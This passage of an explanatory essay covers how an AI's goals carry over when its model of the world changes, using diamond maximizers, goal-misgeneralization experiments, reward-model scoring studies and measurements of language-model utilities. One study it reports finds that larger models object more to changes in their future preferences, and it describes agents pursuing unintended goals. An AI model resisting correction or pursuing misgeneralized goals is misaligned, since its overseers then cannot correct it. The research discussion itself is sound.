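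The alternative is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused them. This avoids guessing how the model will represent carbon. But every picture has a chain of causes, including the stone, the light it reflected, the camera and the person who decided to take the photograph, so the designers have to specify which cause they mean. They must also specify whether the goal covers only the stones in the pictures or everything of the same kind. No diamond in the hidden sector caused a picture, so diamonds there count only if the goal covers everything of the same kind. Carbon-14 diamond would have produced the same pictures, which is a reason to include it, but some kinds of glass would have produced similar ones.

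Goals that refer to causes carry a stranger danger. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) warns that a distant superintelligent machine could run so many simulations of AIs like ours that our AI couldn't tell whether it was one of them. The distant machine would then be the most probable cause of our AI's labelled pictures, and it could choose what "diamond" referred to. Arbital credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

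How much this matters depends on how an agent reasons about copies of itself. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a distant machine is running a million copies of it. If it weights each possible world by the number of copies there, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation. If it leaves the worlds unweighted and considers itself equally likely to be any copy within a given world, the probability stays just below 1 per cent. A distant machine might raise that figure by designing simulations that explain what the AI perceives more simply than the real world does.

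Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends building the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens, since no known task for a non-autonomous AI requires it. This would be hard to do, because a capable AI would naturally consider them when, for example, it wondered why we have seen no sign of alien life. An AI too limited to model another dangerous mind is safe from attack by one. The danger is very speculative, but it would arise for any advanced agent whose goal depends on the most probable cause of its data.

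### Valuing computations instead of matter

Designers could also state a goal without referring to matter. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the universe they reason about. In this theory, an agent assigns value according to which programs the universe runs and what they output, whatever the universe is made of.

The agent starts with a list of programs whose outputs it may not know. Each of its hypotheses has its own set of physical states, such as arrangements of atoms or fields, and specifies how those states depend on the outputs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running.

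For example, suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The lamp carries some information about the output, which suggests that something has run the program. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, so under the transform the probability that nothing has run it is at most 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit either way, the program might not be running. After applying the transform, the agent can discard the physical states. Hypotheses about atoms and hypotheses about fields both become claims about programs, which the agent can combine.

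The method requires the agent to be uncertain about the outputs. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, every universe trivially contains the answer, and asking whether a universe has computed it makes no sense. The theory therefore represents beliefs with sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, which is what "infra-Bayesian" refers to.

To build a diamond maximizer, the designers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, perhaps an early version of quantum mechanics, and write a program that simulates how matter develops under that theory. A history rich in diamond counts as real if the universe runs its simulation. Ordinary matter qualifies as long as it behaves as the old theory predicts, so the goal need not change if physicists discover something beneath quantum fields. The approach's developers say that no theory is uniquely right to choose,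 and they don't settle how to handle a theory that involves chance.

A computer simulating a diamond also runs the program, so the goal, taken literally, seems to give the agent no reason to prefer real diamond. AIXI-atomic ignored gemstones because it believed that they were simulated, whereas this agent might accept a simulation. Its score also depends only on the best history that the universe runs, so one very large simulation might be enough.

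Another difficulty is that the theory allows only preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs certain programs, but it can't rule out others, because a closer look at the physics might reveal them. Under such preferences, the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world can't do any harm, however miserable its inhabitants are. Most people would disagree. The developers consider several possible responses, including that humans don't reason as perfect physicalists or that the mathematics is wrong somewhere, but they don't settle on any of them. The restriction isn't a problem for a diamond maximizer, because it would never want less diamond.

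This agent would count the diamond in the hidden sector. It would also count crystals there made of something unlike carbon, if they behaved like the diamond described in the program. The designers decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon when they write the program. If the program represents a nucleus only by its electric charge, carbon-14 counts. If it also includes neutrons, the designers have to specify how many are allowed.

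### Preferring events to worlds

Most of these proposals assume that a utility function applies to complete descriptions of the world. The AI researcher Abram Demski argues against this view, which he calls reductive utility, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. On this view, a possible world is a full physical configuration, and a computable function gives each one a number. If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks.

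Demski's alternative uses the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. An agent has a probability and a value for each event it can think about, such as "this stone is a diamond". It can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", but no event has to describe the world completely, and it may always be possible to add more detail. The axioms don't require a basic level of reality from which everything else follows. Diamonds and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience.

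The values do have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = (P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The value of an event is thus the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities.

An agent like this doesn't need to evaluate whole worlds. Suppose it gets 10 points if it ever presses a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. No program could always work out the score from a complete record of an endless history, because it could search forever for a press that never comes. But the agent can still give the event "I will press it some day" a probability *p*, so its expected score is 20*p* − 10. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the days pass without a press, the expected score falls from 8 points to 2.

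An agent in this framework can take up a new ontology by dividing old events into finer ones. Suppose it gives "the factory makes a tonne of diamond" a value of 10. It then learns about neutrons, and thinks the diamond would have a 99 per cent chance of being carbon-12 and a 1 per cent chance of being carbon-14. It can value both outcomes at 10, or carbon-12 diamond at about 10.1 and carbon-14 diamond at 0, or carbon-12 diamond at 0 and carbon-14 diamond at 1,000. The axioms allow all three choices because each pair of values averages to 10 when weighted by probability.

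The axioms leave the agent just as free in how it treats the hidden sector. If it thinks the sector is equally likely to contain diamond or not, it can value the factory's tonne at 10 in both cases, or at 12 if the sector contains diamond and 8 if it doesn't. It could also swap the 12 and the 8, and would then prefer the sector to contain no diamond. The axioms even allow it to start valuing hidden-sector objects that have nothing to do with diamond, which would be replacement. They require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, and an old preference can be extended consistently in many ways.

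In a review printed below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the reviewer makes a similar complaint. He or she agrees that the ontology problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution in the essay. For the reviewer, a full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove that the result gives useful guidance. Demski hopes to build on logical induction, a method for forming and revising beliefs, including mathematical ones, so that nobody can easily exploit the believer with a series of bets. The reviewer isn't persuaded that this will work, and adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism shows one can address the problem without giving up utility functions.

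In a related discussion, a defender of the approach argued that reconciling two ontologies may take philosophical work that never ends. The example was an economist's picture, in which only individuals' satisfaction matters, and a hippie's, in which people and things have good or bad energy. The two describe largely different things, so averaging them makes little sense. A critic replied that we shouldn't expect mathematics to settle this. Human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and an AI that served people could learn how those preferences change. That may be right about people, but it doesn't help a designer decide how a diamond maximizer should respond to new physics.

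### Concepts that different models must share

None of the proposals so far guarantees that a new model will contain anything that corresponds to the old goal. The theorem by Wentworth and Lorell guarantees this for natural latents, their name for hidden variables that meet two conditions. For a variable Λ and two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, the conditions are as follows.

1. Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). The parts are independent once Λ is known.
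2. Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

If two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and both use natural latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, so the agents have the same concept under different names.

Few real quantities meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also show how the errors add up. Suppose Carol, who has no idea how biased a coin is, flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The first result is nearly redundant, because she can usually guess it from the second batch. She is in much doubt only if the coin is within about 3 percentage points of fair. On average, the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss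 of a fair coin. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first result.

The quality of the bound depends on the choice of parts. With 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating every roll as a separate part gives a poor bound because the errors grow with the number of parts. Treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two parts gives a much better bound because each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias.

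A third example involves time. Some features of a system persist for a long time while the rest soon become scrambled, so the persistent ones are roughly a natural latent between its earlier and later states. A diamond's crystal structure will be the same next year, but we can predict almost nothing about the exact vibrations of its atoms then from their vibrations today. Any later theory that explains why the diamond stays so much the same should therefore contain enough information to recover its crystal structure.

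Some useful concepts are not natural in this sense. The heights of a brother and sister are related, but no interesting quantity can be determined from the brother's height alone and also from the sister's alone. If an agent's goal depended on such a loose relationship, there would be no guarantee that it would translate to a new model.

If the old model covered only the look and hardness of stones, carbon-14 diamond falls under the old concept, because it looks the same as ordinary diamond and is equally hard. But it is about a sixth heavier than an ordinary diamond of the same size. If the old model also predicted weight, the two models disagree about such stones, so the theorem does not apply, because it assumes that they agree. The theorem also does not cover the hidden sector, about which the old model predicted nothing. The agent can be confident that "diamond" still has a meaning in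 the laboratory. Whether the new model uses the same variable for crystals in the hidden sector depends on the model, though it probably would if they were made of the same carbon.

### Whether hand-written goals cause the problem

The reader who criticized Arbital's diamond example thought that designers would rarely need any of this machinery, because an agent could learn what a word refers to and then relearn it under new physics. He added that the more promising proposals he knew of defined an AI's behaviour in terms of its percepts, rather than trying to locate a programmer among the objects in its model. He expected a good theory of language learning to do the same, and to explain how a learner connects words to a world it doesn't yet understand. About six months later he still considered the objection serious, and said that Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. Everyone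 he had asked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had fallen back on a subtler justification that he had never seen published.

Children's word learning offers some support. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of its likely meanings before they hear it. A learner that can do this could plausibly find the meaning again after its theory changes.

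The objection is strong against goals written in a fixed ontology, but for goals stated in other ways, the difficulty mostly moves elsewhere. Suppose an agent learned "diamond" from 10,000 labelled pictures, and trains on them again after it discovers neutrons. Its designers have to tie its goal to whatever this procedure finds and keep the agent from tampering with the labels. None of the pictures was labelled "carbon-14", so the procedure will classify carbon-14 in some way that nobody chose.

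An agent could ask its programmers about such cases. But Arbital points out that the agent needs a concept of a programmer, which may not survive the change of model either. If its goal defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not be able to find anyone to ask. Designers could define the programmers by what arrives through a particular webcam or keyboard, but then anyone who controlled the device would count as a programmer, and the agent could lose track of the real programmers if someone replaced the device. A more general definition would again rely on concepts that may not survive a change of model.

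This reply is most convincing if the whole model changes at once. The discovery of neutrons wouldn't affect a model of people and keyboards, so an agent that models the world at several levels could use that one to find its programmers and ask them about carbon-14, which it represents at another level. But if a discovery changed how the agent represented people, the agent would need another way to identify its programmers before it could ask them.

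## Goals learned in training and objects never met there

Few AI systems now in use contain a utility function that somebody wrote. Engineers build a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the network does well on a large set of examples. If the network has goals, they come from this process.

At first glance, this suggests that a system should be as indifferent to hidden-sector objects as a paperclip maximizer is to sand. If all the system's values come from training, and no training example contained such an object, then nothing has given the object a value.

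Training produces a network that computes an output for any input in the right format, not a table of values that would have no entry for a new object. The network's output for a new object depends on which features it learned to respond to and whether the object has them. That output could be neutral, but nothing in the training ensures that it will be.

A network's output can't depend on objects that make no difference to its input. The objects in a hidden sector are like this until someone discovers them. After that, they can appear in images, measurements or text, and the network will respond to them in some way.

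### Four ways to like a yellow line

Suppose engineers train an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, and the agent learns to score the objects it sees. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light. If nothing else in the training mazes is red, green or shaped like a line, the agent could learn to score objects for being yellow, for containing red, for containing green, or for being shaped like a line.

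| What the rule rewards | Yellow line | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The shape of a line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All of these together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More training on yellow lines couldn't distinguish the rules, because every rule gives a yellow line a score of 1. But the rules give different scores to the three objects the agent has never met. The quick answer assumes that every agent learns the fourth rule.

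In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time over 102 runs, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. One experiment used 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which fixes the network's starting state and the mazes it sees. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The researchers concluded that each agent had learned to detect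 its goal mainly through a particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line.

Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Its training differed from that of the other 511 only in the random seed.

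So luck can decide how much an object attracts an agent that has never met one. The gem didn't replace the agent's goal, though, because training had finished before the gem appeared and meeting it changed nothing in the agent. The goal the agent had learned already included yellow gems, although its trainers had only shown it lines. The third premise of the argument for goal preservation was therefore false, because the new object did have the features on which the agent's choices depended.

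### What happens far from the training data

A gem at least resembles a line of the same colour. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more regular pattern for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. As inputs became less familiar, a network's outputs often moved towards a constant, close to the single answer that would have done best across its training examples. They observed this in eight datasets of images and text. They attribute it to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the network's later layers, so that the output comes mostly from fixed terms that don't depend on the input.

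The constant needn't be zero. In one of their tasks, a network predicts the reward for each label it could give an image and for declining to answer. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one earns −4, and declining earns 0. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for any label is (1 − 9 × 4)/10, or −3.5. A network that predicts these averages for a very strange image will make the cautious choice and decline to label it.

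But suppose engineers train an evaluator on familiar objects with scores from 0 to 10 and an average of 6. If its score for a completely strange object drifts towards 6, that object will outrank every familiar object with a lower score, only because the evaluator doesn't recognize it.

The tendency Kang and colleagues describe has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and they don't claim to know exactly when it holds. A hidden-sector object in an otherwise ordinary laboratory might also look familiar enough that the network's learned features determine the object's score, as with the gem.

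Evaluators of this kind play a large part in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and can then score any response. Developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text that a model treats as a unit. Each model's vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including scraps of computer code, emoji and blank spaces. Every token received a score, though people had probably never compared most of them as answers to such a question.

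When the researchers searched one model for its best and worst longer answers, meaningless strings of programming terms scored low rather than neutral, both as the best thing ever and as the worst. More common words also tended to score higher in most of the models. For the question about the worst thing, this held in eight of the ten even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. A newly coined name for a hidden-sector object might therefore score lower simply because it was rare.

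A reward model doesn't act on its scores, so a score of this kind isn't a terminal value. But a language model learns from these scores, so an accidental score for an unfamiliar object can influence how the language model acts.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah proposed, for cases in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and generally ignored it.

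A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at staying alive. It didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent. One chose actions, and the other, called the critic, estimated future reward. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall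 and the other part to move right, so no single utility function described both, although the argument for goal preservation requires one.

In another of their games, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so every key was worth picking up. In the test, keys were twice as common as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned it no points. On Yudkowsky's account of Deep Blue, a rational agent drops a means that no longer serves its end. This agent had apparently learned to collect keys without learning what they were for, so it could not notice that the extra ones were useless. A system trained with hidden-sector tools could come to collect them in the same way.

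More varied training helps. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level later found them anywhere. These fixes depend on knowing what to vary. The experimenters knew that the coin could be somewhere other than the right-hand end, but designers who don't know about a hidden sector can't put its objects in a training level.

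### Training against the worst case

Training usually aims for the highest average reward, so rare situations have little influence on what an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether it would help to minimize the agent's greatest regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best reward the agent could have got in an environment and the reward it did get.

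Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses that coin gets 1 point in each of the other 999 levels, for an average of 0.999. An agent that seeks the coin averages 1. A training procedure that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible may stop at the first agent. But the first agent's greatest regret is 1 and the second's is 0, so a procedure that scores agents by their greatest regret distinguishes the two.

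The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes maximum regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they didn't always find the policy with the least regret. The result is promising for situations that designers can generate but might neglect. It helps less with a hidden sector, because no training level there would make the wrong goal incur regret.

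*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment doesn't distinguish two goals, training there may produce an agent with the unintended one. In its main example, a system trained on labels that are all correct may learn to predict either the truth or what the human engineer would say, and the two differ in cases that would fool the engineer. The paper also discusses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned how the environment really works. But that theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, so a system could come to understand a hidden sector perfectly without that determining what it would want there.

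Most of these agents played small games, so they are weak evidence about larger systems. A language model was trained on text about so many things that few objects would be entirely new to it, and it can first encounter a new object through a description in familiar words.

### Asking language models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have preferences that a utility function can represent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

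They didn't need every pair. With *N* outcomes, their method samples 2*N* log₂ *N* pairs by default, which for 500 outcomes is about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible ones. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and adjusted these numbers to fit the answers using the formula

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

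The researchers measured coherence mainly by how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, accuracy was 92.0 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Accuracy also rose with a model's score on a general test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). In larger models, a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity could predict the utilities fairly well, so the ranking exists inside the network as well as in its answers.

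The study found some disturbing values, such as unequal weights for lives in different countries, and found that larger models objected more to large changes in their future preferences. The argument for goal preservation implies that more coherent agents would do this, but objecting to a change when asked about it isn't the same as resisting it.

The basic measurement has held up on newer systems. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it on seven models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. As the paper's title suggests, a preference that a model expresses needn't give it an incentive to act, so this result may matter less than it seems.

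### What happens when the questions change

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model has a real preference for something, its preference for a better version should usually be at least as strong. They took outcomes from the earlier study and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. People and a second language model checked these seven-step ladders, and 100 remained. The researchers compared every step with 30 other statements and counted how often a model's rate of choosing the ladder's outcome rose or stayed level at each step from the weakest version to the strongest.

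| Model | Ladders in order, without reasoning | Ladders in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Each percentage covers comparisons of a ladder with one statement. The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, contrary to the claim that coherence grows with scale. Letting a model reason before it answered affected consistency more than its size did.

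The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even the lowest figure is far from what chance would produce in that case. But the test is also lenient, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes. The results are therefore compatible with real but rough preferences, and they don't support assigning an exact number to each outcome.

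Context also affects such choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make them while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and also with no task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category varied a good deal. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model valued one life in one region as much as two in another, a shift of that size could change the two to almost five, or to less than one.

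The forced choice may be part of the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that making a model choose between two options introduces artifacts and makes its answers very sensitive to framing, although it is hard to tell which value has priority without some such conflict.

### New pairs and new objects

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted function's predictions on choices left out of the fit, which were new pairs of outcomes already in the set. This limit matters for hidden sectors because each outcome has its own μ, so the function assigns no value to an outcome outside the set. The language model will still answer a question about such an outcome, but the fitted values don't predict its answer.

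The formula that takes a network's internal activity as input could supply the missing value, because it gives a number for any description. How far to trust that number depends on the same kind of generalization as before.

The outcomes include physicists discovering a new fundamental particle. A model might give this a high utility because it values knowledge, expects useful inventions, or repeats the enthusiasm of the texts it learned from. None of these reasons would mean that it valued the particle for its own sake. To test for that, one could ask the model to choose between a world with more of the particles and a world with fewer, where nobody in either world ever detects or uses them. If the model were indifferent, its choices would split evenly once the two options had been presented in both orders. An uneven split would be only weak evidence of terminal value until it had survived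 changes of wording and context.

So these methods can show how a model responds to a description of a new object, but not, in advance, how it would respond to the object after learning the new physics, because that learning might change the features its preferences depend on.

### Whether separate networks learn the same concepts

If different networks learn the same concepts, a goal should be easier to translate from one network to another, or to a later version of the same network. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses the hypothesis that basic features of the world lead almost all minds to similar concepts. The theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which this must happen. According to the related Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable.

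Mazeika and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They compared models' utilities in pairs and found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them. They suggest that the models' descriptions and evaluations both converge because their training data overlap. If that is the cause, the similarity reflects what is on the internet more than what the world is like, and it might not extend to physics that nobody has written about.

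The reward models agreed less. Christian and colleagues had ten of them rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had also ranked. The average correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, two reward models would put a random pair of items in the same order about 78 per cent of the time, and a reward model and the visitors about 65 per cent of the time. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. The language model from which developers had built a reward model also affected its ranking. However, the visitors weren't a representative sample of humanity, and they saw pictures that the models weren't given.

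Both studies compare evaluations, so they test only indirectly whether concepts are shared. Two networks could have the same concept of a computer but assign it different values. They could also give every familiar object the same value while having different concepts, like the four rules that gave the yellow line the same score.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the answer depends on the kind of concept. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs or tables, there may be no better way to do so than by the features people use, so greater intelligence shouldn't make these concepts stranger. Theoretical concepts are less stable. People have replaced their ideas of fundamental physics several times since ancient Greece but have kept much the same idea of a dog, and a system beyond human ability would probably invent its own physics and mathematics. It would also invent specialized concepts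 for particular tasks, as people invented the pawn for chess, and another mind would have no reason to arrive at those. The essay offers no experiment, but its argument suggests that a goal about dogs would be safer than one about physical fields. A hidden sector would be a discovery in physics, where the essay expects human and AI concepts to agree least.

### Warmth, trees and happiness

In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant distinguished two ways a learned value could go wrong when a system's picture of the world changes.

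First, the system may fail to rebind the value at all. For example, a system that values warmth might conclude from physics that warmth doesn't exist, like the despairing people in Arbital's example, and drop the value. The participant guessed that a sufficiently intelligent and reflective system would see what warmth corresponds to in physics and carry the value over. If so, the danger would be greatest while the system was still developing, when it understood enough physics to doubt its old concept but not enough to connect it to the new one. By the time it could make the connection, it might no longer have the value.

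Trained systems are particularly open to this, because their values can change without their considering the change. A network that keeps learning physics adjusts the same weights that produce its preferences. If it gradually stops using "warmth" in its predictions, the preference that depended on that concept could fade without the system ever judging the loss by its current values, so the argument for goal preservation wouldn't apply.

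The second danger is that the system rebinds the value successfully but differently from how people would. The participant thought that a concept such as "tree" was probably common to many kinds of mind and would have an obvious counterpart in a new ontology. "Happiness" is much harder to define. When people decide whether an unfamiliar state of a brain or a computer counts as happiness, they rely on intuitions that may not appear in any definition they could give a machine. A system could learn to apply the word as people do in every ordinary case and still lack the intuitions that would guide them in an unfamiliar one.

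Greater intelligence might solve the first problem, but it wouldn't solve the second alone. A very capable system could predict precisely how people would extend their idea of happiness to a new kind of mind. But it would have a reason to extend the idea the same way only if it had learned to value happiness as people would understand it, and ordinary cases can't show whether it had learned that or something that has only matched it so far. The participant added that the problem may matter less for a system with a limited task, since its designers wouldn't have to give it all of human values.
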